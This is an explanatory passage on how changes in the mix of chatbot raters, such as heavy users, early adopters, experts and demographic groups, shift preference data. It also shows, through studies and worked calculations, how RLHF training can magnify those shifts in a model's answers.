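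A larger dataset can have very active raters without depending on any one of them. In the five-country project described earlier, at least half of the 3,603 workers completed 26 or more conversations, so the total was at least about 46,800. The busiest worker completed 249, at most about 0.5% of the total. The busiest tenth of workers could still have supplied a large share, but these figures are not enough to tell.

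Some evidence suggests that results need not change much when a few people give much of the feedback. Chang and colleagues gave their preference-predicting model information about which of the five most active workers had made a judgement, but this did not improve its predictions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) averaged a set of rating differences twice, weighting every pair of ratings equally and then every annotator equally, and the averages differed by less than one point in each category. Both checks are small, the second covering only 44 cases, and involve recruited annotators. Ordinary users choose how much to use a product, so the heavy users among them may differ more from everyone else.

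Some heavy users of ChatGPT may express emotion to it more often than most users do. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, analysed nearly 40 million interactions automatically and surveyed some users. Emotional conversations were rare overall. The study also looked at heavy users of the voice mode, defined as the 1,000 people who sent the most messages in that mode on a given day. Only a small group of them often expressed emotion in their conversations, and people in that group were more likely to say that they considered ChatGPT a friend.

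The researchers point out that averages over the whole platform may hide such a small group, though it might be easier to see in ratings. People who think of a chatbot as a friend may rate a warm answer differently from people who want help with a spreadsheet, and if they also send many more messages, they will be overrepresented in the thumbs data. This is a guess, because the study did not collect ratings.

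### When a few votes decide a ranking

A few unusual judgements can matter when a result is close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested leaderboards that rank models from people's choices between two answers. One such leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, computes its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models. The researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two closely ranked models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores to check that the order had changed.

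On Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes moved a version of GPT-4 from second place to first. It had been almost level with the top model, another version of GPT-4, and the two removed votes were losses by the second-placed version to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect on Bradley–Terry scores. If the fitted model gives the favourite a 95% chance of winning and the favourite loses, that result pulls on the scores 19 times as hard as a win would have.

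Other rankings varied widely in how easily they changed:

| Data | Removals that change the leader | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building websites) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
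| MT-bench, judged by people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench was the most stable of the AI rankings. This may be because expert judges rated the models' answers to 80 carefully designed questions, or because it compared only six models. In *Study*, a February 2026 MIT News article about the research, senior author Tamara Broderick suggests that some of the influential votes on the crowdsourced sites may have been misclicks or lapses of attention. Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because the basketball ranking was also very sensitive and its data came from game results, not votes. When two competitors are nearly equal, a few results will decide which ranks first, even if the data are reliable.

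Huang and colleagues also tested the worst case by choosing the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most. Losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. They did not examine who cast the influential votes, so the study is not evidence that heavy users control the leaderboard. It does show that the number of votes needed to change the leader can be small enough for one active visitor to supply.

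This problem affects a reward model less, because the model depends on the size of a gap and not only on which side is ahead. Suppose answers in style B beat answers in style A by 505 to 495 in 1,000 comparisons, and one heavy user cast 20 of the votes, all for B. Without that user, A wins by 495 to 485. Removing the user would change the order on a leaderboard, but the fitted reward gap would only move from 0.02 in B's favour to 0.02 in A's, which would barely affect training. To move the reward by much, a group of heavy users would have to supply a large share of the ratings and disagree substantially with everyone else.

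## Do early users and experts judge differently from later, ordinary users?

New raters change the average only if they judge differently from the old ones. The longest record of early and late judgements comes from online product reviews. Book reviews make the effect of changing raters particularly easy to see, because the text stays the same while its readers change.

### The first people to review a book

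Li and Hitt (2008), in *Self-Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, argued that a product's first buyers choose it by taste, so they are not a random sample of its eventual buyers. In Li and Hitt's model, buyers know some things about a product before they pay, such as who wrote a book, and find out others only afterwards, such as how good the book is. Let x be a person's liking for the features visible in advance, and q the quality that the person goes on to experience. A person buys if

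x + τ × (expected quality) − price > 0

where τ sets how much quality matters compared with the visible features. When people expect little of an unfamiliar product, only those with a high x buy it.

Early ratings mislead if x and q are correlated. If ρ is that correlation, the expected error in the first ratings is about

error = ρ × (standard deviation of q / standard deviation of x) × (early buyers' average x − everyone's average x)

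Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, q has a standard deviation of 0.2, ρ is 0.5, and only the keener half of people buy. The first ratings are then about 0.09 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of a star on Amazon's 1-to-5 scale. An author's fans would make the first ratings too high in this way. Early adopters of commercial software may be unusually sensitive to faults, which would make ρ negative and the first ratings too low. There is no error if ρ is zero or if everyone buys.

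To test the model, Li and Hitt collected 135,485 Amazon reviews of 2,203 hardback books published between January 2000 and February 2004. For each book, they fitted a curve to the running average of all ratings posted so far. This average fell over time for 70.8% of the books, rose for 18.2%, and showed no significant trend for 11.0%. Across the whole sample, the average started about 0.42 stars above its long-run level of 3.89, and half of that excess disappeared in about four and a half weeks.

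Two other results fit the idea that fans buy first. Ratings were more likely to fall if the author had already published many books. For 427 books, the average dropped below its long-run level before recovering, which the model predicts if later readers take the fans' praise at face value, buy the book and regret it. Reviews by the author's friends don't seem to explain the pattern, since leaving out each book's first five reviews hardly changed it.

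The percentages probably overstate how common real trends are. Each running average includes nearly all the reviews in the previous one, so a few chance ratings can produce a long, smooth slope. Li and Hitt also had to use the number of earlier books as a stand-in for readers' tastes. Still, people normally review a book once, so the fall can't come from the same readers changing their minds.

### Other reasons why ratings fall

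Godes and Silva (2012), in *Sequential and Temporal Dynamics of Online Opinion*, separated the time a book had been available from the number of reviews it already had. They also controlled for the calendar date, because if reviewers across a whole site are becoming harsher, every book will seem to decline as it ages, even if its own readers are no different. With that control, ratings rose the longer a book had been available. But each review was, on average, lower than the one before it, even after adjusting for the time, the book and the reviewer.

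One of their explanations is that a long list of reviews from very different people makes it hard to tell whose opinion to trust, so more readers buy the wrong book. This weakens Li and Hitt's interpretation of the time trend, but it doesn't rule out selection by taste. Adjusting for how generous a reviewer usually is removes the effect of harsher reviewers arriving, but not the effect of usually generous reviewers arriving whom this particular book doesn't suit.

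The reviews already on the page can also influence who posts next. Moe and Schweidel (2012), in *Online Product Opinions*, modelled the decision to post separately from the choice of rating. They found that positive ratings encouraged people to post and negative ones discouraged them. Occasional posters tended to follow the existing ratings, while frequent posters tried to stand out. *What Influences Customers' Online Comments*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article about research on 2,436 people's ratings of 200 products, reports that the more involved customers lowered their ratings to stand out. When opinions were divided, the less involved and more positive customers tended to stay silent. A small group of critics can therefore come to supply most of the ratings and lower the average, even if customers like the product as much as before.

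This mechanism should be weak for thumbs data, because chatbot users generally can't see how other people rated an answer. Moe, Netzer and Schweidel provide some support for this in *Social Media Analytics*, reporting that opinions fell most steeply in discussion forums, where people respond to one another, and did not fall on blogs, where they interact least.

### Raters who gain experience

Raters' tastes can also change as they use more of a product. In *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*, McAuley and Leskovec (2013) studied about 15 million ratings of beer, wine, food and films. Their model assigned each of a person's ratings to one of five experience levels and made separate predictions for each level. A person's level could rise or stay the same over time, but not fall. The model estimated each person's pace from the ratings, so some people started at the top level and others never reached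 it.

These personal timelines predicted people's most recent ratings with about 10% less squared error, on average, than a single timeline for the whole community. Two people at the same level of experience tended to rate a product similarly even if they rated it years apart.

On the beer site RateBeer, beginners gave higher ratings than experienced users to almost all lagers, and experienced users gave higher ratings to almost all strong ales. The two groups' ratings of a given beer differed by up to half a star. Yet McAuley and Leskovec found no significant difference between the groups' overall average ratings. If chatbot users differ in the same way, a company that tracks only total approval could miss a large change in which answers people like.

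The comparison between beginners and veterans reflects both learning and departures. Users who gained experience slowly were more likely to leave, so the veterans are partly a selected group. Following people by the date they joined, as researchers have done on Reddit, helps to separate the two effects. McAuley and Leskovec used a model to infer a quantity from ratings, which they interpreted as experience. They estimated individual timelines only for people with at least 50 ratings, so the result applies best to committed raters.

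As chatbot users gain experience, they could partly offset the effect of newcomers on the preference data. Rapid growth keeps the average user inexperienced, but when growth slows, the people who stay become more experienced, and the data could move back towards veterans' tastes.

### Early users are not necessarily experts

Early users, experienced users and experts are not necessarily the same people. Someone who joins late can't become an early user, but they can gain experience by using the product. Expertise depends on the question, so a programmer may be an expert judge of an answer about code but a novice judge of one about diet.

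People who are experts in a subject often have little experience with AI tools. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to judge AI answers in their own fields. The psychologists had worked in their field for 15 years on average, but none had used AI tools in their practice or research. Only three of the dietitians had, so these experts were probably close to beginners with the product.

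Nearly all the direct evidence on how people judge AI answers concerns expertise. No published study seems to have compared how a chatbot's early adopters and later users judge the same answers. Studies of experts can indicate how preference data might shift as raters' knowledge changes, but they can't establish how early adopters judge.

### How far apart experts and other raters are

The clearest disagreement comes from literary writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 readers from university creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers to compare passages of up to 450 words that imitated well-known authors. The readers didn't know whether a person or an AI model had written each passage. When the models had only instructions and examples, the creative-writing readers strongly preferred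 the human writing, while the general readers preferred the AI's. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, both groups preferred its writing to the human passages.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) has such a similar design that it should not count as independent confirmation, but its majority verdicts make the size of the change easier to see:

| How the AI model learned the author's style | Trained readers preferring the human text | General readers preferring the human text | Gap |
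|---|---|---|---|
| From instructions and examples | 82.7% | 44.0% | 38.7 points |
| From further training on the author's works | 37.8% | 31.1% | 6.7 points |

The gap between two groups of raters therefore depends on the AI writing they judge. If the share of raters who are trained readers fell by 40 percentage points, the average would move by about 15 points with the first kind of AI writing and by less than 3 with the second. A change in raters that badly distorts one model's preference data may barely affect its successor's.

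General readers also disagreed more with each other. For the first kind of AI writing, their agreement on quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected this because general readers have diverse tastes. When raters disagree more, their choices between two answers will usually be closer to an even split, so a reward model trained on those choices will learn smaller gaps between the answers' scores.

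Low agreement between experts and other people can reflect more than noise. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured how closely experts and crowdworkers agreed when rating the same text summaries, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Crowdworkers agreed with one another at about 0.5, and experts at between about 0.4 and 0.8, depending on which quality of the summaries they were judging. Agreement between the two groups never exceeded 0.25. Because members of each group agreed more with one another than with the other group, the two groups were probably applying different standards.

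Evidence from health advice points the same way but is less precise. The dietitians and psychologists judged 25 pairs of answers in their field, and ten lay users per field judged the same pairs. The researchers did not report how often experts and lay users agreed, but they compared both groups with an AI judge, GPT-4:

| Field | Experts agreeing with one another | Experts agreeing with GPT-4 | Lay users agreeing with GPT-4 |
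|---|---|---|---|
| Dietetics | 75% | 64% | 80% |
| Mental health | 72% | 60% | 80% |

From these figures, experts and lay users must have disagreed at least 16% of the time in dietetics and 20% in mental health, and possibly much more often. But experts disagreed with one another about 27% of the time, so these minimums don't establish a large gap between the two groups. The results still suggest that replacing human experts with an AI judge could move preference data towards lay tastes, although newer judges may behave differently from GPT-4.

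Experts and other raters sometimes agree. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' advice about medicines with a chatbot's. Beginner, advanced and expert evaluators all preferred the physicians' answers in at least 97% of 70 cases. The choice of raters may matter little when one answer is clearly better.

Experts also aren't always harder on AI. *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025) compared survey questions written by an AI model with versions that had been through AI pretesting. Most of the 13 experts preferred the original AI versions, while general participants were divided.

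### What each group rewards

The dietitians and psychologists prioritised accuracy and objected to misleading claims about carbohydrates and to diagnoses based on vague symptoms. Lay raters may miss such errors, but expertise does not always make people better at finding them. In the comparison of advice about medicines, beginners reported factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, advanced evaluators in 33% and experts in 56%, so judgements don't move steadily in one direction as knowledge of a subject increases.

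Experts seem to judge an answer's length by whether the detail is useful. The dietitians and psychologists generally preferred short, clear answers, though some praised a longer one when it taught the client something. GPT-4's judgments more often favored detail for its own sake. Lay users agreed with GPT-4 more often than experts did, so they may share this preference, but they gave no reasons for their choices.

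Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, found less of a divide. Three doctors and three patients compared doctors' answers about inflammatory bowel disease with answers from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and both groups rated ChatGPT's as more complete. But the doctors considered the human answers more accurate, while the patients considered them more empathetic. With only three people in each group, one unusual rater could have caused either difference.

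Those patients' view of empathy is unusual. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, which combined the results of many studies, found that patients, clinicians and outside raters generally considered AI answers at least as empathetic as physicians' answers. Replacing expert raters with lay raters might therefore do little to change how strongly the data favor a warm tone.

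The groups may differ more in what they notice besides that tone. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, with no assigned role, as a friend or as a therapist. Both roles made its replies more soothing, but as a friend it was more likely to agree with the person about who or what was to blame.

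Two clinically trained raters and 94 American adults examined a sample of the replies for this kind of endorsement. A majority of the lay raters recognised only 18 of the 30 instances that both experts identified. Lay raters also found the replies about equally helpful, with average scores of 2.87 out of 4 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the model without a role.

The 60% detection rate is uncertain. Its plausible range runs from 42% to 75%, and even the two experts agreed only moderately about endorsement. Chi and colleagues also asked the experts to identify behaviours, not to choose the reply they preferred. Their study is therefore evidence that lay ratings can miss something experts see, but not that the experts would have rated the friendly replies lower. Similarly, some expert testers of OpenAI's April 2025 update felt that something was wrong with the model, though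 ordinary users seemed to like it.

There is less evidence on formatting. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, online participants preferred a chatbot's answers to physicians'. The chatbot's answers were more structured, but they also contained more validation and more praise for seeking help, so the preference may have had nothing to do with structure. The dietitians and psychologists also liked well-organised answers. None of these studies varied only the formatting and compared how experts and lay people responded.

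### From books to chatbots

Selection by taste should apply to chatbots as well as books, but it is hard to predict whether it makes early feedback too favorable or too harsh. Early enthusiasts may forgive mistakes because the technology excites them, or they may find more mistakes because they test it harder. The effect may be smaller than for books because most people can try a chatbot for free, whereas in Li and Hitt's model the price helps to keep less interested people out. The error in the feedback should shrink further as a chatbot reaches more of its eventual users.

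The downward trend in book ratings is a poor predictor of how thumbs data will change. A reader reviews one fixed text, usually once, whereas a chatbot user may rate hundreds of answers from a series of improving models. The user's standards may also change over that time, as McAuley and Leskovec's results suggest.

Chatbot users also judge answers to their own requests, whereas early and late readers of a novel judge the same text. Even when two users ask the same question, they may need different answers. *ExPerT* (2026) tested this with 16 people who rated answers to questions they had submitted. Their average satisfaction was 4.01 out of 5 when the AI model took their stated expertise into account and 3.59 when it did not.

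The sample was small and young, but the result shows a limit of the comparisons between experts and lay raters, most of which asked people to judge answers to someone else's question. A chemist might agree with a beginner about which explanation of a reaction is best for beginners, yet give that explanation a thumbs-down when it answers the chemist's own question. The thumbs data would then record a disagreement even though the two people have the same standards.

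## How much do age, gender, politics and culture explain about what raters prefer?

As more people use a chatbot, its users become more varied in age, gender, politics and nationality, as well as in expertise. How much these groups' judgments differ depends on the question. For example, conservatives and liberals differ substantially over whether a racist post is offensive, but men and women barely differ over whether someone in a dilemma should choose the more empathetic option.

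### Offensive posts and unsafe conversations

Some of the clearest differences come from research on social media posts. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. The raters also answered questions about their beliefs.

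For the five anti-Black posts, the ratings of offensiveness differed as follows:

| How the raters differed | Association with higher ratings | Share of variation among raters |
|---|---|---|
| Black rather than White | d = 0.30 | about 1% |
| Women rather than men | d = 0.32 | about 2.5% |
| Conservative rather than liberal | r = −0.37 | 14% |
| Stronger racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | 26% |

The gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, is d, and r is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The last column follows from these associations and the make-up of the sample. The racial gap also looks small in the original units, with Black raters giving the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and White raters 3.59. Beliefs predicted ratings better than race or gender did, so a company that recorded only those two traits would miss most of what separated the raters.

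The direction of political differences also depended on the content. More conservative raters found the anti-Black posts less offensive, but they tended to rate swearing and posts in African American English as more offensive. Adding many conservative raters could therefore change which posts scored highest while barely changing the average for a mixed set of posts.

The associations were weaker in a second study by Sap and colleagues, in which 173 people rated 571 posts. For anti-Black posts, only beliefs about racism, free speech and the harm of hate speech had significant or nearly significant associations with the ratings, while race, gender and politics did not. Five carefully chosen posts can produce larger gaps between raters than a broad collection.

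*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) covers 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor-quality work, 104 Americans remained, each of whom had judged every conversation. Differences between groups therefore can't come from judging different conversations.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The gap is 34 percentage points, but with so few raters it could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 60 points. The researchers also picked the conversation as an illustration, so it is probably not typical.

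Homan and colleagues studied a larger set of 1,340 conversations, with raters from the United States and India, and found that traits affected ratings in combination. For example, the effect of gender depended on ethnicity and was especially pronounced for South Asian and East Asian women. The severity of harm in a conversation also affected some ethnic groups' ratings more than others'. But dividing people this finely leaves few in each group. The study draws several conclusions about Indigenous raters, who made up only 10 of the 252.

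Later work suggests that demographics explain little of the DICES ratings overall. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, used raters' demographic traits to predict their ratings in five datasets. They found that these traits predicted ratings of chatbot safety only weakly, and were better at predicting ratings of politeness, offensiveness, toxicity and the quality of doctors' communication with patients. This is compatible with the lynching example, because a group can react strongly to a few conversations without being stricter in general. A model of general strictness will mostly miss such reactions.

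Expertise made a clearer difference. In 34% of the DICES conversations, a safety expert at the company disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters, nearly always because the expert considered the conversation unsafe and the majority did not.

### Different people ask different questions

Preferences between ordinary answers matter more for most preference data, because most users are not trying to provoke a chatbot. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 AI models about subjects of their choice and scored the answers from 1 to 100. The researchers asked them to spend some conversations on their values and others on a controversial subject, so PRISM contains more contentious material than everyday use does.

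The models' ranking varied with participants' location. Compared with the overall ranking, one version of Llama fell seven places among participants in Asia, one version of Mistral rose seven places in Africa, and PaLM 2 fell four places in the United States. These are among the largest moves in the data, so chance probably exaggerates them. Even between random samples of 100 participants, the best-ranked model among the top ten varied considerably.

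It is also unclear how much of the difference reflects taste, because groups raised different topics. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ identity more than men did, and older people asked more about elections and travel. Participants in every other region raised abortion less often than Americans did. Kirk and colleagues tested many such links between identity and topic, and 11% were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance alone.

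A difference in topics can look like a difference in preferences. Suppose men and women both approve of 80% of a chatbot's recipes and 50% of its answers about elections. If elections make up 60% of men's questions and 20% of women's, and the rest are about recipes, men will approve of 62% of answers and women of 74%, a 12-point gap even though both groups have the same standards.

The two explanations have different consequences for a company training a reward model. If women's share of the feedback rose in this example, average approval would rise too. But a reward model scores an answer to a particular question, and men and women here agree about each kind of answer, so with enough data on both topics the model would learn the same scores whoever asked. If men and women disagreed about the same answers, a change in women's share would change the scores.

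Kirk and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing models on a subset in which each participant had the same number of conversations of each type. They also looked at groups of nearly identical questions. In one group, seven religious and seven irreligious participants had asked whether God exists. People still disagreed about the answers even when their questions were nearly the same. This shows that individuals differ in more than the topics they raise, but it is weaker evidence that demographic groups disagree with each other.

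### Age and ordinary answers

The largest recent study of ordinary answers, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), found that age mattered most. In the study, 23,404 people in Britain and the United States talked to two unnamed models at once and picked the better one. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

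The clearest example is Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, which ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older. Older participants also declared ties more often, in 12.5% of their comparisons, against 9.7% for the youngest group. A reward model trained only on wins and losses doesn't use ties, so older raters may have slightly less influence on it.

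But ranks make the disagreement hard to measure. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny difference in taste can move one several places. The composition effect depends on how far apart the groups' approval rates are, which ranks don't measure. Participants also chose their own topics, so age differences in what people ask may explain part of the result. All three researchers work for Prolific, a company that recruits research participants and has a commercial interest in demand for balanced samples.

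When participants rated the two models on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% when they chose an overall winner. Two answers in an ordinary conversation rarely differ in safety. Group differences measured on deliberately provocative material may therefore have little effect on most preference data.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found much smaller differences. They showed 550 people short dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs or hide it from the team. For each dilemma, about ten people chose between two actions, one of which expressed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness.

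The groups' averages were close. Men and women differed by at most 2 percentage points on any of the four traits, and raters from England and the United States by at most 4. The largest gap between age groups was 6 points, between people aged 18 to 34, who chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, and those aged 45 to 54, who chose it 41% of the time.

These averages cover hundreds of dilemmas, so disagreements in opposite directions could cancel out. For example, younger people might favour empathy more at work and less within the family. The raters also came mainly from Britain and the United States, so the study is weak evidence about culture. They chose between courses of action, not between chatbot answers that might differ in length or tone.

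Two smaller studies also found little effect of demographics. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compared answers from AI models and human therapists. Age, gender and education did not significantly predict people's ratings of the answers, but experience of therapy did. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) tested whether people preferred AI answers that had been rewritten to be safer. Location, language and experience had no significant overall effect, but the study had only 57 participants and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

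### Predicting one person's judgement

Two studies found that knowing someone's demographic group hardly helps predict their ratings. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues trained a model to predict how 5,002 Americans would label toxic comments. The basic version had a separate component for each person. They then added components for people who shared a gender, age group, level of education or sexual orientation, and compared the results with those from randomly assigned groups.

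The real groups did no better than the random ones. For men's labels, for example, accuracy was 67.7 out of 100 with real gender groups, 67.6 with random groups and 68.0 with no groups. The "ecological fallacy" in the title is the mistake of assuming that each member of a group behaves like the group's average. But the basic model had already learned from each person's own labels, so the experiment tests only whether adding demographics improves its predictions further.

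*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) also tested predictions for people whose labels were not in the model's training data. Its five combined datasets, which include DICES, contain 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. For raters who were in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education improved the predictions, and adding each rater's identification number improved them much more. For new raters, adding demographics barely improved predictions compared with using the text alone.

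The model seems to have used demographics to identify individual raters. Most of the improvement for familiar raters came from people with a unique combination of traits. The model had learned little about how, say, older people in general judge a text. However, the five datasets had no common measure of politics, which was a stronger predictor than race or gender in the first study by Sap and colleagues.

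Xu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. Their model processes each rating through specialised components chosen according to the rater's demographics, and it outperformed competing models for every demographic group in the toxicity data. It also did well on offensiveness and doctors' communication, but not on chatbot safety, where the demographic signal was weak. But in four of the five datasets, at least 85% of the raters appeared in both the training and test data, and the model also learned about each rater individually. Its success therefore doesn't contradict the finding that demographics barely help predict the ratings of people the model hasn't seen before.

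People also rate inconsistently, which limits how well their preferences can be predicted. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a PRISM participant who scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The paper also examines PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests to an AI model are. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

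In the PluriHarms analysis, age, gender, race, income and politics explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent people's ratings were. Groups could still differ in what they prefer, since two equally inconsistent groups can have different average ratings. The analysis had 97 raters, so it may have missed small effects.

Even so, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points higher for harm, on average, than the less consistent half. A company could therefore replace its raters with people of the same age, gender and politics and still see its harm ratings change substantially.

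### Why a small gap can still move the average

Weak predictions about individuals are compatible with real differences between groups. Statisticians split the total variation in judgements into two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between the groups' averages

With two groups, the part between them is

variance between groups = w × (1 − w) × gap²

where w is one group's share of the judgements and the gap is the difference between the groups' averages. Squaring makes a small gap very small: a gap of 0.1 contributes at most 0.0025.

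Suppose 55% of younger raters and 65% of older raters prefer answer A to answer B, and each group supplies half the judgements. Overall, 60% prefer A. The variance of a yes-or-no judgement is p × (1 − p), where p is the share who say yes, which is 0.24 here. The difference between the age groups accounts for 0.0025 of that, or about 1%. Knowing a rater's age doesn't help predict the choice, because the best guess is A for both groups and is right 60% of the time overall whether or not we know the rater's age.

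If older raters' share of the judgements rises from 20% to 80%, the percentage choosing A rises from 57% to 63%, and the fitted reward gap between the answers nearly doubles, from 0.28 to 0.53. This happens even though age was useless for predicting individual raters' choices.

The share of variance that a trait such as age or politics explains is a poor guide to how much a change of raters matters. Individual differences largely cancel out in a big sample, but a difference between groups does not. With 10,000 independent judgements, chance would typically move the average by about half a percentage point, so a shift of 6 points would be unmistakable. The shift caused by changing the mix of raters grows in proportion to the gap between groups, while the share of variance grows roughly with the square of that gap.

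Actual shifts in users, and the gaps between groups, are often smaller than in this example. Among ChatGPT users whose names could be classified as masculine or feminine, the share with feminine names rose by about 32 percentage points. With a gender gap of 2 points, the largest that Taubenfeld and colleagues found, that rise would move the average by only about 0.6 points. With the gender gap in how offensive raters found anti-Black posts, it would move the average by a tenth of a standard deviation. Both calculations assume that men and women give feedback equally often.

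### Questions with the largest gaps

Gaps tend to be largest when the content concerns the raters' own group or touches their political beliefs, as with the lynching conversation and the anti-Black posts. Orlikowski and colleagues noted the same pattern in earlier research on LGBTQ people's ratings of homophobic content. The general collections of comments used in the prediction studies contain less such content, which may be one reason demographics did so little to improve the predictions.

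People also disagree more about values than about quality. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated how important various features of an AI model were. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with fairly little spread. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with answers scattered across the scale. These figures describe disagreement among individuals, but groups can differ more on questions where individuals disagree more.

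Nationality is often too broad a category to explain what raters prefer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee et al., 2026) cites a 2024 survey that asked young Malaysians whether to keep privileges for Malays and indigenous peoples or treat all races and religions equally. Respondents were almost evenly split, at 49% to 48%, but 73% of young Malays supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. If the ethnic or regional mix of a chatbot's Malaysian users changed, their average view could change considerably even if their number stayed the same.

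The researchers' own experiment is less informative about group differences. Twenty Malaysians judged whether AI answers to local questions were acceptable, with three people judging each answer. For 79% of the questions, a majority accepted more than one answer, which Chua and colleagues interpret as a sign of several valid cultural perspectives. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced the same result for about 80% of the questions.

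Everyday questions usually produce small gaps, but tone and manners may be an exception. In the datasets that Xu and colleagues compared, race was the strongest demographic predictor of how people judged politeness, and age was the strongest for doctors' communication with patients. Together with the age differences that Petrova and colleagues found, this makes it plausible that an influx of older users would change which style of answer wins, even on uncontroversial subjects. None of these studies measured the gap in style preferences on identical chatbot answers, so its size is unknown.

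## What happens to the model when the raters change?

A change of raters matters to users only if it changes the answers they get. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one warm in tone and one plain, and 40% of a chatbot's early users prefer the warm one, compared with 65% of later users. Early users supply 80% of the preference data at first and 20% after a period of growth, though no individual user's preference changes.

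At the start, the warm answer wins 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 65% = 45% of comparisons. After the growth, it wins 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 65% = 60%. The Bradley–Terry reward gap, log(p / (1 − p)), moves from −0.20 to +0.41. The reward model goes from scoring the plain answer slightly higher to scoring the warm one somewhat higher, and the chat model trained on those scores can change far more.

### Why training enlarges the shift

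As before, τ sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model (many papers write β instead). Liu and colleagues give the exact solution to the problem of maximising reward under this penalty:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(r / τ) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It disappears when one answer is compared with another:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / τ)

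With τ = 0.1, training on the early data multiplies the odds of the warm answer by about 0.13, while training on the later data multiplies them by about 58. The last column of the table assumes the starting model was equally likely to give either answer.

| Later users' share of the data | Raters choosing the warm answer | Reward gap | Odds multiplied by | New model gives the warm answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
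| 20% | 45% | −0.20 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 60% | 55% | 0.20 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 80% | 60% | 0.41 | 58 | 98% |

A 15-point change in the preference data becomes an 86-point change in the model because the reward gap is the logarithm of the raters' odds. This makes exp(gap / τ) equal to those odds raised to the power 1/τ. Here the power is 10, and (60/40)^10 is about 58.

If τ were 1, the model would give the warm answer 45% of the time and then 60%, exactly as often as raters chose it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this match also requires the starting model to favor neither answer. With a smaller τ, the model exaggerates the majority's preference. Near an even split, each percentage-point change in the raters' choices changes the model's rate by about 1/τ points. At τ = 0.1, even the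 0.6-point shift calculated earlier for ChatGPT's changing gender balance could move the model from 50% to 56%.

Without any penalty, a model that simply maximises reward always gives the answer that the majority of raters prefer. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, this happens even though the majority is only 51%. They call the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse". *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates the result and adds that the loss falls disproportionately on groups underrepresented in the preference data.

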